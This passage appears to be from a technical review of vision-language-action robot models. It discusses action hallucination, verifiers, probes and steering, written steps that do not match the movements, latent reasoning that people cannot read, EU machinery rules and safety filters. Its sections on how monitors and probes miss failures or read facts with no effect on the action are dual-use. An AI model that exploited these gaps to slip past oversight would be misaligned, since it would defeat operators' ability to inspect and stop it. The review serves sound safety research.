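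Vision-language models learn from images and text that don't show what happens when someone pushes or lifts an object. Chen and colleagues therefore doubt that understanding the request and recognizing the objects gives a robot nearly all it needs to choose an action. For example, a full pan and an empty one can look the same from the side but need different grips.

A success rate doesn't show why a robot succeeded or failed. A robot might put the pan in the sink because it handles heavy objects well, or because the test closely resembles its training data. If it fails, it may have chosen the wrong object or let the right one slip. An object absent from the robot data may still have appeared many times in the pretraining images, so success with it doesn't show where the ability came from.

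Chen and colleagues propose changing one factor at a time. A tester could keep the request the same and fill the pan with water, or keep the scene the same and change the request. They particularly recommend requests that depend on properties people can name but cameras can't detect, such as "the heavier cup". A tester can then record separately whether the robot chose the correct cup and whether it lifted it properly.

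The criticism of success rates is convincing, but the argument about training is weaker. Pretraining on images and text is unlikely to teach a model about weight or friction. However, a VLA also trains on robot demonstrations and receives new images as it moves, so it could learn to adjust when a pan starts to slip. The paper gives examples from published systems but no new experiment measuring how much VLAs learn this way.

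Tests of a speech-to-action model would need to separate hearing from understanding and movement. Zhao and colleagues came close by comparing typed and spoken instructions on the same tasks. A further test could give the kitchen request with and without the words "keep it away from the laptop". If the pan passed close to the laptop both times, the model would probably be ignoring the rule. In a hybrid pipeline, testers can already score the plan and its execution separately, as Ju and colleagues did.

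Chen and colleagues also point out that robot benchmarks assume every instruction is possible and acceptable. Vision-language models can often recognize an impossible request, but robot training may weaken this ability, and a benchmark without such requests would not reveal the loss. The refusal test for ELLSA is a partial exception, but it included no dangerous requests.

### Movements between two safe paths

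Some failures may persist no matter how much data a model has. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) use "action hallucination" for a generated movement that breaks a physical or environmental constraint, such as passing through an obstacle. They study models that turn random noise into movement, as Speech-π0.5 does, and assume that the movement changes continuously with the noise. They also assume that the model has perfect information about the scene and the task, so errors in hearing or vision would add to the failures they describe.

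The main result concerns situations with separate groups of safe movements. In the earlier example, the pan can pass to the left or right of the laptop but not over it. Suppose one noise value, z_L, produces a path on the left and another, z_R, produces a path on the right. As the noise changes gradually from z_L to z_R, the path must also change gradually, so some noise value in between produces a path over the laptop. Noise values very close to that one also produce forbidden paths. Together, these values have a probability greater than zero, so the model will occasionally generate such a path.

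Flow matching avoids the average path that a simpler network would learn, but under these assumptions it still produces some paths in between. How often they occur depends on the width of the forbidden gap and on how sharply the path changes with the noise. Suppose a single random number decides the side, both sides are equally likely, and the forbidden gap is 40 centimetres wide. If the path shifts by at most 4 metres per unit of noise, the gap spans at least 0.1 units of noise. The model draws its noise from a bell curve about 0.4 high at the centre, so about 4 percent of paths would cross the laptop. If the path changed ten times as sharply, the figure would be 0.4 percent.

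Soh and Lim prove a general version of this calculation for any number of safe groups. Their experiments used small artificial problems, not a robot or a VLA, so nobody knows how large the effect is in a model like Speech-π0.5. A model can also avoid the problem by always passing on the left, which has no drawback as long as the left side is free. When the robot generates only a very short movement at a time, all the safe options may be connected, but it still has to commit to one side before it reaches the laptop.

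The result doesn't apply to VLAS, which chooses among separate bins and can switch from left to right without passing through the middle. Soh and Lim suggest a similar remedy for continuous models, which is to make a discrete decision such as "pass on the left" before moving. A symbolic plan could include that decision, but the planner would then have to choose a side that is free.

Tasks that need precise contact, such as gripping a mug, pose another difficulty. In one example, seven numbers describe a grasp, but good grasps can differ only in height and in the angle around the mug. The other five dimensions must be almost exactly right. Halving the tolerance in those five shrinks the space of good grasps by a factor of about 2⁵, or 32, and the model has to concentrate its output to match. Flow matching can still do this by narrowing the range of possible movements a little at each step,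 and the number of steps needed grows only slowly with precision.

### Adding a verifier to an unreliable generator

Small errors compound over long tasks. If a robot has at most a 99 percent chance of making a useful move at each of 50 steps, it completes the task at most about 60 percent of the time. An obvious remedy is to generate several complete movements, check each one with a verifier, and carry out the first that passes. The verifier can be any program that accepts or rejects a proposed movement, and it may be wrong. Soh and Lim next show when this remedy helps.

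Suppose 10 percent of the proposals are good, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of good proposals and 1 percent of bad ones. The chance that a proposal is good and accepted is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that it is bad and accepted is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. About 9 percent of the movements the robot carries out would therefore be bad, compared with 90 percent without the verifier.

On a longer task, perhaps only 1 percent of proposals are good. The chance that a proposal is good and accepted is then 0.009, and the chance that it is bad and accepted is 0.0099. Slightly more than half of the accepted movements would therefore be bad, even though the verifier is no less accurate. The robot would also need about 157 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of accepting anything. If the share of good proposals shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, the number of attempts needed to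 find a good one grows exponentially.

Soh and Lim conclude that a verifier should guide the search as well as filter its results. If it detects that every path over a laptop is bad, the generator should stop generating such paths, so that a larger share of the remaining paths are good. Checking after each stage also helps because a robot that has turned off a stove doesn't have to generate that movement again when a later one fails. Both methods require the system to divide the task into parts that a program can check, and a symbolic plan already divides it that way.

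### Learned skills have the same problem

Defenders of speech-to-action models can reply that many hybrid pipelines also use neural networks. A validator may approve move(pan, sink), but if a VLA carries out that step, its motor commands are just as hard to verify. The VLA can still generate a path across the laptop, and its success rate in tests has the same statistical limits. In SLoSa's robot trials, five of the 19 plans that the verifier accepted failed during execution.

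The plan still reduces what developers have to test, even though the reply is correct about each step. With ten skills, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps. A validator can check the order of steps in any of them, so developers can concentrate on testing the ten skills. This works only if each skill performs equally well whatever came before it, or if its preconditions state the exceptions. For example, a skill for carrying a pan might pass every test with an empty pan but fail after a step that fills the pan with water.

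The remaining uncertainty also adds up across skills. If each of five skills has completed 500 trials without a failure, each could still fail 0.6 percent of the time, and a task that uses all five could fail about 3 percent of the time. The validator's proof doesn't lower that figure, because it assumes that every action has its stated effect.

A hybrid pipeline can allow more checking by using a conventional motion planner for some steps. The planner calculates the whole path before the arm moves, so software can check the path against a three-dimensional model of the kitchen. For move(pan, sink), the check would include the path's distance from the laptop, which is reliable only if the model places the laptop correctly and the arm follows the path accurately.

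## Inspecting a model that writes no plan

After an accident, an investigator can read a hybrid pipeline's log to see what the robot was trying to do. VLAS and Speech-π0.5 leave no such record, and an operator can't read their next step before the robot moves.

Engineers can try to read the missing information from the network's activations with probes, or they can train the model to write its next step before it acts. Some newer models also reason before they act, but in vectors instead of words.

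### How to train a probe

To build a probe, an engineer runs the robot model on recorded tasks and saves the activations of one layer at each moment. Each moment also gets a label for the fact of interest, such as whether the gripper is holding the pan. The robot model itself doesn't change. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

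ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the total is 1.5 and the probe gives a probability of about 82 percent that the gripper is holding the pan. Training adjusts w and b until the answers match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large classifier might compute the fact from traces of the camera image, whereas a linear probe can only detect what the network already represents fairly directly.

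Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA, a model that takes typed instructions. They used ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts a black bowl on a plate, and kept five successful runs of each. Detector software labelled every frame with facts such as on(bowl, plate) and grasped(bowl), much like the facts in a PDDL state. OpenVLA's language model has an embedding layer followed by 32 more layers, and each of these 33 layers produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. Lu and colleagues trained two probes on each layer's vectors, one for the state of the objects and one for the state of the action.

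Accuracy was above 0.90 on most layers and clearly lower only on the embedding layer. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but they found no such pattern.

Lu and colleagues point out that the task was easy. Apart from the two bowls, every object was in the same place in all ten tasks, and the bowl always went to the plate. High accuracy can also come from unbalanced labels. The researchers removed facts that were true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of frames, but they did not balance the rest. If a fact is true in 5 percent of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95 percent of the time.

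One of the labels, should-move-towards(plate), comes close to describing what the robot is trying to do. But in these runs a robot that had picked up the bowl always took it to the plate, so a probe could give the right answer just by detecting the bowl in the gripper. The experiment doesn't show whether the probe would reveal that a robot was heading for the wrong place.

The kitchen request would also need facts that a probe could not learn from this data. The simulated scene included a stove, but it stayed off in every run, so the researchers had to drop the label turned-on(stove). To train a probe for that label, an engineer would need some recordings with the stove on and some with it off.

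Lu and colleagues also built a display for operators that shows the camera image next to the list of predicted facts and marks each change in green or red. After the run, the operator can use a slider to go back through the images and facts frame by frame, which would be useful to an investigator. The facts also go to a symbolic reasoning system, which could detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in a drawer. The researchers leave it to future work to make that system intervene.

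### The next movement is harder to read

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four VLAs, including π0 and π0.5. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for the position of the robot's hand, and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation. Scores for the coming movement were well below these, and were about a third lower on recordings of real robots than on simulated data.

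The high scores for position are not very surprising, since most of these models receive measurements of the arm's position as input. An operator would learn more from the next movement, but the probes read it less well. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that models trained on varied human demonstrations keep several possible movements open, and note that real recordings are also noisier.

In models like π0.5, the probes read the vision-language part of the network, which finishes running before the action expert receives its random starting numbers. If those numbers determine whether the pan passes to the left or the right of the laptop, an operator can't predict the side from any probe on the vision-language part.

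### Detecting a task that has fallen behind

A probe can be useful without describing the next movement. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, trained one on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remains. The labels need no human work. In a successful run of length T, the remaining share at time t is:

ζ = 1 − t/T

During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share of the task that would remain in a run of average length. Suppose taking the pan to the sink usually takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, half the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.8 remains, the robot is behind by 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds a threshold.

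The researchers trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs and tested it on 600 others, half of which had failed. A randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 91 percent of the time. The next table gives the share of failures each monitor caught when its threshold allowed false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. SAFE is a classifier that uses the same activations, and Robometer is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that monitors the camera images.

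| Monitor | Trained on failed runs | Caught halfway through | Caught by the end | Average point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 19% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE, simple version | Yes | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, version with memory | Yes | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 34% | 72% | 56% |

The progress probe does reasonably well for a monitor trained without examples of failure, and it takes only 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 for Robometer. But it misses more than a third of the failures and detects few of them in the first half of a run.

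On a real arm, results varied a lot between tasks. A score of 1 means the monitor separates failed moments from successful ones perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a failure may be a few spilled beans that barely change the image. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 and conclude that their method beats the others. However, the six scores in their table average 0.72, and those of a rival monitor, FAIL-Detect, average 0.76, so their claim to beat the others on the real robot is doubtful.

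An alarm from this probe means the task is running late, but an operator still has to find out why. The probe could detect that the robot is stuck at the stove knob, but it would probably miss the robot moving a pan over the laptop if the task stayed on schedule.

### A readable fact may have no effect on the movement

Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a progress probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, which has had no robot training itself. This probe separated failed from successful runs with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the one on π0.5. Robot training helped, but most of the information was available without it. The probe may mostly detect how far along the task looks, which it could do even if the robot didn't use that information.

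A network of two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose h₁ encodes the position of the sink and h₂ the position of the laptop, and the speed of the hand is:

speed = 2h₁ + 0 × h₂

A probe could read the laptop's position perfectly from h₂ even though h₂ has no effect on the robot's speed. An operator would then see "laptop detected" on the display while the robot carried the pan straight over the laptop. To find out whether h₂ affects the robot, someone has to change it and see whether the movement changes.

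Häon, Stocking and colleagues introduced experiments of this kind for VLAs in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They compared vectors in the network's layers with the model's vocabulary and grouped those with related meanings, such as speed or direction. Strengthening a group while the model ran changed how the robot moved, both in simulation and on a real arm. These parts of the network can therefore influence the action, which a probe alone could not have established.

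Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with the probe itself. At each step, their controller checks the probe's reading. If it is outside the desired range, the controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back. When the reading r is above the upper limit m, the change is:

u = (m − r) × w / ‖w‖²

For example, suppose a probe with weights (3, 4) predicts that the hand will lift an object 0.15 metres, and the limit is 0.10. The reading has to fall by 0.05. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the controller adds −0.006 to the first activation and −0.008 to the second, which lowers the reading to 0.10 metres.

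They tested this on π0.5 and compared it with a reworded instruction and with the earlier steering method. The table gives the share of runs with the desired behaviour:

| Desired behaviour | Unchanged model | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues | Buurmeijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
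| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large effects for a method that adds about 1 percent to the computing time. But each perfect score comes from 50 runs, so by the calculation in the previous section, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8 percent.

The mug result is the most informative about inspection. The controller keeps the probe's reading in the desired range by design, but Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover the robot's behaviour. In 26 percent of runs, the robot still held the mug by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. A display connected to the probe would have shown the correct grasp in those runs.

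A steering experiment can show that adding a vector makes the robot prefer the handle, but the model may normally choose by some other means. Activation patching gets closer to the normal process. A researcher runs the model on two instructions, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the action changes to match. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this method to the action experts of two models to find out where language affects the movement. It counts only a handful of earlier studies that look inside VLAs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which transfers activations between tasks in six models, lists six earlier intervention studies, none of which covered more than three types of model.

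All four probing and steering studies above used models that take typed instructions. Because Speech-π0.5 is built on π0.5, the same methods should work on it, but the probes would need to be retrained on its activations. An engineer would also want a probe that detects whether the word "laptop" is still present in the later layers.

### Writing the next step before acting

A model that can produce text could write what it is going to do. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski et al., 2024) introduced this idea, called embodied chain-of-thought, which adapts the written reasoning of language models to robots.

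Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to alternate between writing and moving. Before each stage of a task, it writes the full list of steps, the steps already completed and the one to do next. For the kitchen request, the text might be:

```
Plans: turn off the stove; pick up the pan; put the pan in the sink
What has been done: turn off the stove
Now I need to do: pick up the pan
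```

A cook could read this list as easily as a symbolic plan, and it is complete before the robot starts moving. But the steps are in ordinary English and don't state preconditions or effects, so a plan validator could not check them without a translation. The format also has no natural place for a rule that applies throughout the task, such as keeping away from the laptop.

The text can also be right when the movement is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes that it will pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. In one of the paper's tests on familiar tasks, the written steps were correct every time, and most failures came from the movements. Wu, Li and colleagues use the term "embodied CoT faithfulness" for whether the robot's actions bring about what the text describes. This is related to, but slightly different from, a problem in language models, where the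 written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

SEAL, the proposed remedy, corrects the mismatch while the robot is running. The model writes its next step and then generates ten possible movements. A simulator runs each one to the end of the step. GPT-4o, a separate vision-language model, receives an image from the start of the task, the predicted final image and the written step, and checks whether the step has succeeded. The robot carries out the first movement that passes.

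SEAL completed 94 to 97 percent of runs on familiar tasks, where the paper reports an 8 percent gain from checking. The gain over earlier methods reached 15 percent on new combinations of familiar steps, such as putting A and C in the basket after training on A with B and on C alone. With a changed camera angle and background, SEAL succeeded in only 45 percent of runs, but this was over 17 percent better than the next-best method. The check seems to help more when the model is trained on more varied data. Wu, Li and colleagues think this is because a model with more skills produces more varied movements, some of which don't fit its text.

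These gains depend on conditions that a real kitchen doesn't offer. All the experiments took place in simulation, and SEAL predicted the results with copies of the same simulator, so its predictions were about as good as they could be. A real robot would need a detailed digital copy of the kitchen or a learned predictive model, and either could be wrong about whether a pan will slip. Checking ten candidates also caused a delay of 347 milliseconds, more than the roughly 215 that Speech-π0.5 saved by leaving out the transcript, although the hardware may have been different.

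GPT-4o makes errors of its own. The paper reports that it misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object, and scenes where something blocks the view. GPT-4o also judges only the beginning and end of a movement. If the pan crossed the laptop on its way to the sink, the final image would still show a pan in the sink, and GPT-4o would pass the movement.

Like a plan validator, SEAL can't detect a misheard request. If the model wrote "pick up the can" instead of "pick up the pan", SEAL would select movements that pick up the can, but a person reading along could stop the robot first.

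How far the text controls the movement depends on the design. In the original π0.5, the action part receives no language except the written subtask. The model of Wu, Li and colleagues receives both the written step and the full request. It can write one step and still respond directly to some word in the request, which may be one reason why its movement can differ from the step it writes. An engineer could test the text's influence by changing the written step, for example from "pick up the pan" to "pick up the cup", and checking which object the robot reaches for.

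### Reasoning that nobody can read

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that text is the wrong medium for a robot's reasoning. A step such as "put the pan in the sink" stays the same for several seconds while the robot produces many action chunks, so it gives little guidance on the movement needed at any moment. Text also cannot conveniently express exact distances, angles and speeds. A picture of the goal has a similar weakness, because it shows where the pan should end up but not how the hand should move now.

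The model represents its intermediate results as vectors called continuous thoughts. For each run of 16 motor commands, the model produces up to two thoughts and compresses each into 128 numbers. The action part then uses them to generate the commands in four chunks of four.

To make these numbers useful, training passes the compressed thoughts to a second copy of the model, whose weights follow a moving average of the first copy's. The second copy must predict the correct movement from the thoughts, the images and the instruction, and training penalizes the first copy for the second copy's errors. Training also pushes the compressed numbers towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that both copies use the same range of values.

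The method improved results most when something about the task had changed. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that alters the scene or the instruction, average success rose from 58.0 percent with π0.5 to 64.0 percent. When objects were in new places, it rose from 26.8 to 39.3 percent. The share of subtasks completed was 40.4 percent higher than with π0.5 on one real robot and 26.3 percent higher on another. These appear to be relative increases. The first robot had only ten runs per task.

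Removing the thoughts lowered success when the objects' positions or the goal changed, so they do affect the movement. But none of the four reduced versions replaced the thoughts with text, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit a model with written steps would have had. The argument about precision is convincing for the path of a hand, but weaker for the order of the stove and the pan, which a short sentence can express.

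Without a written plan, a person can inspect almost none of the model's reasoning. An operator who opened the log would find up to 256 numbers for each short run of movement. The paper calls the model's thoughts "verifiable" in the sense that another copy of the model can use them to predict better actions. The training does not reward thoughts that a person can understand.

The paper instead reduces the thoughts to a few dimensions and plots them as a path. In one experiment, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw the socks to its right. The path began like those from runs with the socks on the left and ended like those from runs with them on the right. In another, people threw irrelevant objects into view, and the thoughts stayed in one region until the green socks appeared.

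Such plots can help a researcher who has comparison runs of the same task, but a cook who has just asked for the pan has no such runs. A probe trained on the 256 numbers, which are the values the action part receives, might recover some facts, but only those for which someone had collected labels.

### What each substitute provides

None of the substitutes matches a symbolic plan in timing, readability and influence on the action all at once:

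| | When it is available | What a person can read | How far it determines the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic plan** | Before the first movement | Every step, with its expected effects | Fixes the order of the skills, but not the path of the hand |
| **Probe** | At each step during the task | Answers to questions chosen in advance | Not at all, unless engineers also use it for steering |
| **Written reasoning** | Before each stage, sometimes with a list of all stages | Steps in ordinary English | Influences the action, but the movement may not match |
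| **Continuous thoughts** | Just before each short run of movement | Numbers or plots | Influence the action, together with the images and the request |

The robots in the continuous-thought experiments called the model two or ten times a second, which is too fast for an operator to approve the thoughts even if they were readable. Written steps last for seconds, so a person has time to object, but only if the robot waits.

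An investigator has more time and can combine sources. Suppose the text reads "put the pan in the sink", a probe shows that the network had registered the laptop, and the robot's path crosses the keyboard anyway. The fault is then probably in generating the movement, rather than in hearing or vision. To confirm this, an engineer could rerun the model on the same images and sound with the laptop edited out. If the path stayed the same, the laptop had no influence on it.

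This kind of investigation depends on what the robot has stored. Saving every activation takes a lot of space, since OpenVLA alone produces about 135,000 numbers per token at each step. Saving the inputs, the model version and the random seeds takes less space, and an engineer can recompute the activations from them. The engineer can then use new probes to answer questions that nobody had thought of before the accident.

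### What European law requires a robot to show and record

The European Union regulates such machines under its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230). The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without constant operator interaction. A wheeled kitchen robot could meet this definition, but an arm bolted to the counter would not.

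Where relevant, such a machine must let a supervisor follow it remotely. It must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view of the operation, movement and safe positioning" of the machine and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive.

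These clauses cover what the machine is doing and where, but not its plan or reasons. A good camera view, position data and a reliable alarm would probably let a speech-to-action model comply. A progress probe could contribute to the alarm, but one that misses a third of failures would not be enough by itself.

The regulation also introduces a duty to store data each time the software of a safety function makes a decision, according to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the trade association CEMA. If a separate program stops the arm near a person, the duty covers its decisions. It would not seem to cover a network that only chooses which pan to pick up. After an accident, the log might show when the program stopped the arm, but not why the network had moved it there.

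These duties could widen under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, which amends both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the new regulation exempts machinery from the technical obligations that the AI Act places directly on high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legal acts, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. How much a manufacturer must record about the network itself will depend on the wording of those acts.

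## Enforcing constraints on motor commands

A safety filter between the model and the motors can stop the arm when the pan is heading for the laptop, whereas a probe or a written step can only warn an operator.

A filter's guarantee depends on how well someone can express the rule in measured quantities. A minimum distance between a pan and a laptop is easy to write as a formula, but "don't spill" is harder. "First the stove, then the pan" is also hard, because the measurements at one moment don't show what happened earlier.

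### Limiting the speed of approach

The most formal method uses a control barrier function, written h, which is zero or positive when the robot's state is safe and negative when it isn't. Suppose d is the distance in metres between the pan and the laptop, and the household has set the limit at 0.20. Then:

h = d − 0.20

The safe set contains every state in which h ≥ 0. A program that waited until h reached zero would have to stop a moving arm instantly, so the method also limits how fast h may fall:

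dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α determines how late the robot may brake. If the laptop stays still and the pan approaches it at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes:

v ≤ α(d − 0.20)

With the pan 0.30 metres from the laptop and α at 1 per second, the highest permitted speed is 0.10 metres per second. If the network commands 0.25, the filter cuts it to 0.10. The cap tightens as the pan gets closer:

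| Distance from laptop | Highest approach speed | A command of 0.25 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0 |

Even if the network keeps commanding motion towards the laptop, h can fall no faster than h(0)e^(−αt). The 10-centimetre margin shrinks to 3.7 centimetres after one second and 0.5 after three, but never reaches zero. If α were 5, the filter would leave the command of 0.25 unchanged until the pan was 25 centimetres away and then brake much harder.

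The filter should interfere as little as possible, so it chooses the permitted command u that is closest to the network's command:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For a single distance rule, this removes the excess speed towards the laptop and leaves the rest of the movement unchanged. A command of 0.25 metres per second towards the laptop and 0.15 sideways becomes 0.10 towards it and 0.15 sideways, so the pan can still move past it.

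*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to π0.5. Its system, AEGIS, encloses the gripper and one obstacle in ellipsoids and calculates h from the gap between them. AEGIS needs no retraining and doesn't depend on how the network produced the command.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if several conditions hold. The system must have identified the right obstacle, both ellipsoids must fully enclose what they represent, and the robot must start in a safe state. The filter must always be able to find a permitted command, and the arm must carry it out accurately.

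AEGIS can break one of these conditions itself. To remove stray readings, it discards the 20 percent of measured points farthest from the centre before it fits the obstacle's ellipsoid. If some of those points belong to a corner of the laptop, the ellipsoid may not enclose that corner, and the proof would then not cover it.

If the camera system places the laptop 5 centimetres too far away, a 20-centimetre limit leaves a margin of only 15. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports position errors of nearly 5 centimetres when software tracked a moving object in camera images.

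Agarwal's filter also covers more of the robot. AEGIS protects only against collisions with the gripper, so the forearm can still knock something over. Agarwal's filter uses five ellipsoids for the gripper, wrist and forearm, and updates the hazard's position four times a second. The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds per command on a laptop processor. In simulations with six kinds of hazard motion, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6 to 27.3 percent. A collision meant that the hazard moved by more than a millimetre. The share of episodes with recorded contact fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

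These are large reductions, but a barrier function that met all its assumptions would have prevented every collision with the guarded parts. Better perception would help only partly, because the filter still allowed collisions in 18.4 percent of episodes in the condition where the hazard moved farthest, even when the simulator gave it the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter uses an approximate model of the arm and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction as an experimental result and doesn't claim a guarantee for moving hazards. For the kitchen request, the filter would also need a sixth ellipsoid around the pan, since the five cover only the robot.

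Sometimes no permitted command exists, for example when someone pushes the laptop towards a pan that a wall keeps from moving back. Agarwal's filter then executes the network's original command and logs the event, so the protection disappears when the robot most needs it. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes an emergency stop instead. That keeps the pan away from a stationary laptop, but not from one that is still moving towards it. Another common solution, which *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes in its description of the standard filter, adds a slack variable ξ:

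dh/dt ≥ −αh − ξ

The program penalizes a large ξ but always has a solution. This turns the rule into a strong preference, and the proof no longer applies whenever ξ is above zero.

### Correcting a movement while the model generates it

A filter that checks one command at a time may intervene late. Suppose the pan must stay at least 20 centimetres from the laptop. It is 30 centimetres away, and the network produces a chunk of ten commands that each bring it 1.5 centimetres closer, which would leave it 15 centimetres away. A filter that allowed each command to shrink the remaining margin by up to 90 percent would pass the first six commands and block the seventh, when the pan was only 1 centimetre from the limit.

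English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, check the whole chunk while π0.5 is still generating it. After each of the ten flow-matching steps, their program adds up the commands in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper would be after each one. If B_j is the margin after command j, the rule is:

B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_{j−1}, for j = 1 to 10

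Their value for γ is 0.9, which gives the 90 percent in the example. If the predicted path breaks the rule anywhere, a solver looks for the smallest correction δ to the chunk that repairs it:

minimise ‖δ‖² subject to the rule for all ten commands

The correction consists of 30 numbers, three for each command. Every predicted position depends on all the commands before it, so small changes to the first few can prevent a violation at the seventh. The network then continues from the corrected chunk and can adapt the rest of the movement to the detour. Soh and Lim recommended using checks this way, to guide the generator as well as filter its results.

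The symbolic part of this neuro-symbolic method is a handwritten distance formula, the inequality and the solver. It has no named actions and no facts such as off(stove), so it is symbolic in a much narrower sense than a PDDL plan is.

English and colleagues tested the method on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues that adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks:

| Method | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
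|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| Guidance during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

The abstract reports relative improvements over AEGIS of 6.3 percent in avoiding collisions and 19.8 percent in completing tasks, which are gains of about 5 and 13.5 percentage points. The method therefore mainly helps the robot finish its work more often, especially on long tasks. English and colleagues think that corrections made after generation gradually push the robot into situations unlike its training data. Their method averaged 300 time steps per episode, compared with 262 for AEGIS.

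The comparison may favour the new method, which took the obstacles' positions from the simulator. AEGIS is designed to find them in camera images, and it is unclear whether it was also given the positions here. Even with exact positions, the new method had a collision in about 17 percent of episodes. It models only the gripper and treats each obstacle as a sphere, which can underestimate how much room an awkwardly shaped object needs.

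### Rules about a stretch of time

A barrier function concerns the current state and how it is changing. Signal temporal logic (STL) can state rules about a whole period. It resembles the linear temporal logic used earlier for the kitchen request, but its basic statements compare measured signals with numbers, and its operators can have time limits. The laptop rule for a 30-second task would be:

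□[0, 30] (d ≥ 0.20)

A program can also calculate a formula's robustness, the margin by which a movement satisfies or breaks the formula. For this rule, robustness is the smallest value of d − 0.20 during the period. If the pan's distances are 0.40, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.35 metres, the robustness is 0.04. If the closest distance were 0.17, it would be −0.03. The program can therefore rank possible movements as well as accept or reject them.

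The full system in *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a formula to check the movements of a robot that has a PDDL plan, but the same formula can also serve as a shield for a network that has none. *EvoPlan* learns the formula from recordings of acceptable behaviour instead of having someone write it by hand. These recordings contain no violations, so *EvoPlan* alters copies of them to create bad examples, such as a robot that drives too fast or crowds a person. A search program then looks for a formula that separates the originals from the altered copies.

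The search produced 17 rules from recordings of people steering robots along sidewalks, and all of them must always hold. One requires at least 0.48 metres of clearance. Another requires 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby. This suggests a way to give a number to a vague word such as "away", although distances learned on sidewalks may not suit a laptop on a kitchen counter.

The shield works with networks that choose among a few actions, such as stop, go forward, turn left and turn right. It predicts the next five steps for each action. If the network's choice would break the formula and a person or vehicle is close, the shield substitutes the action with the highest robustness. In simulated driving, the shield reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, while completed routes fell from 32 to 30. In navigation among people, the share of episodes that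 ended in a collision fell from 38.1 to 18.5 percent for one network and from 30.1 to 5.2 percent for a simpler one.

The first network had a memory of its recent actions, and substitutions disrupted it. When the shield chose replacement actions by robustness alone, the success rate dropped by 4.3 percentage points. Nukapotula and colleagues reduced the loss to 1.1 points by also giving some weight to the network's own preference, so the shield doesn't always choose the safest action.

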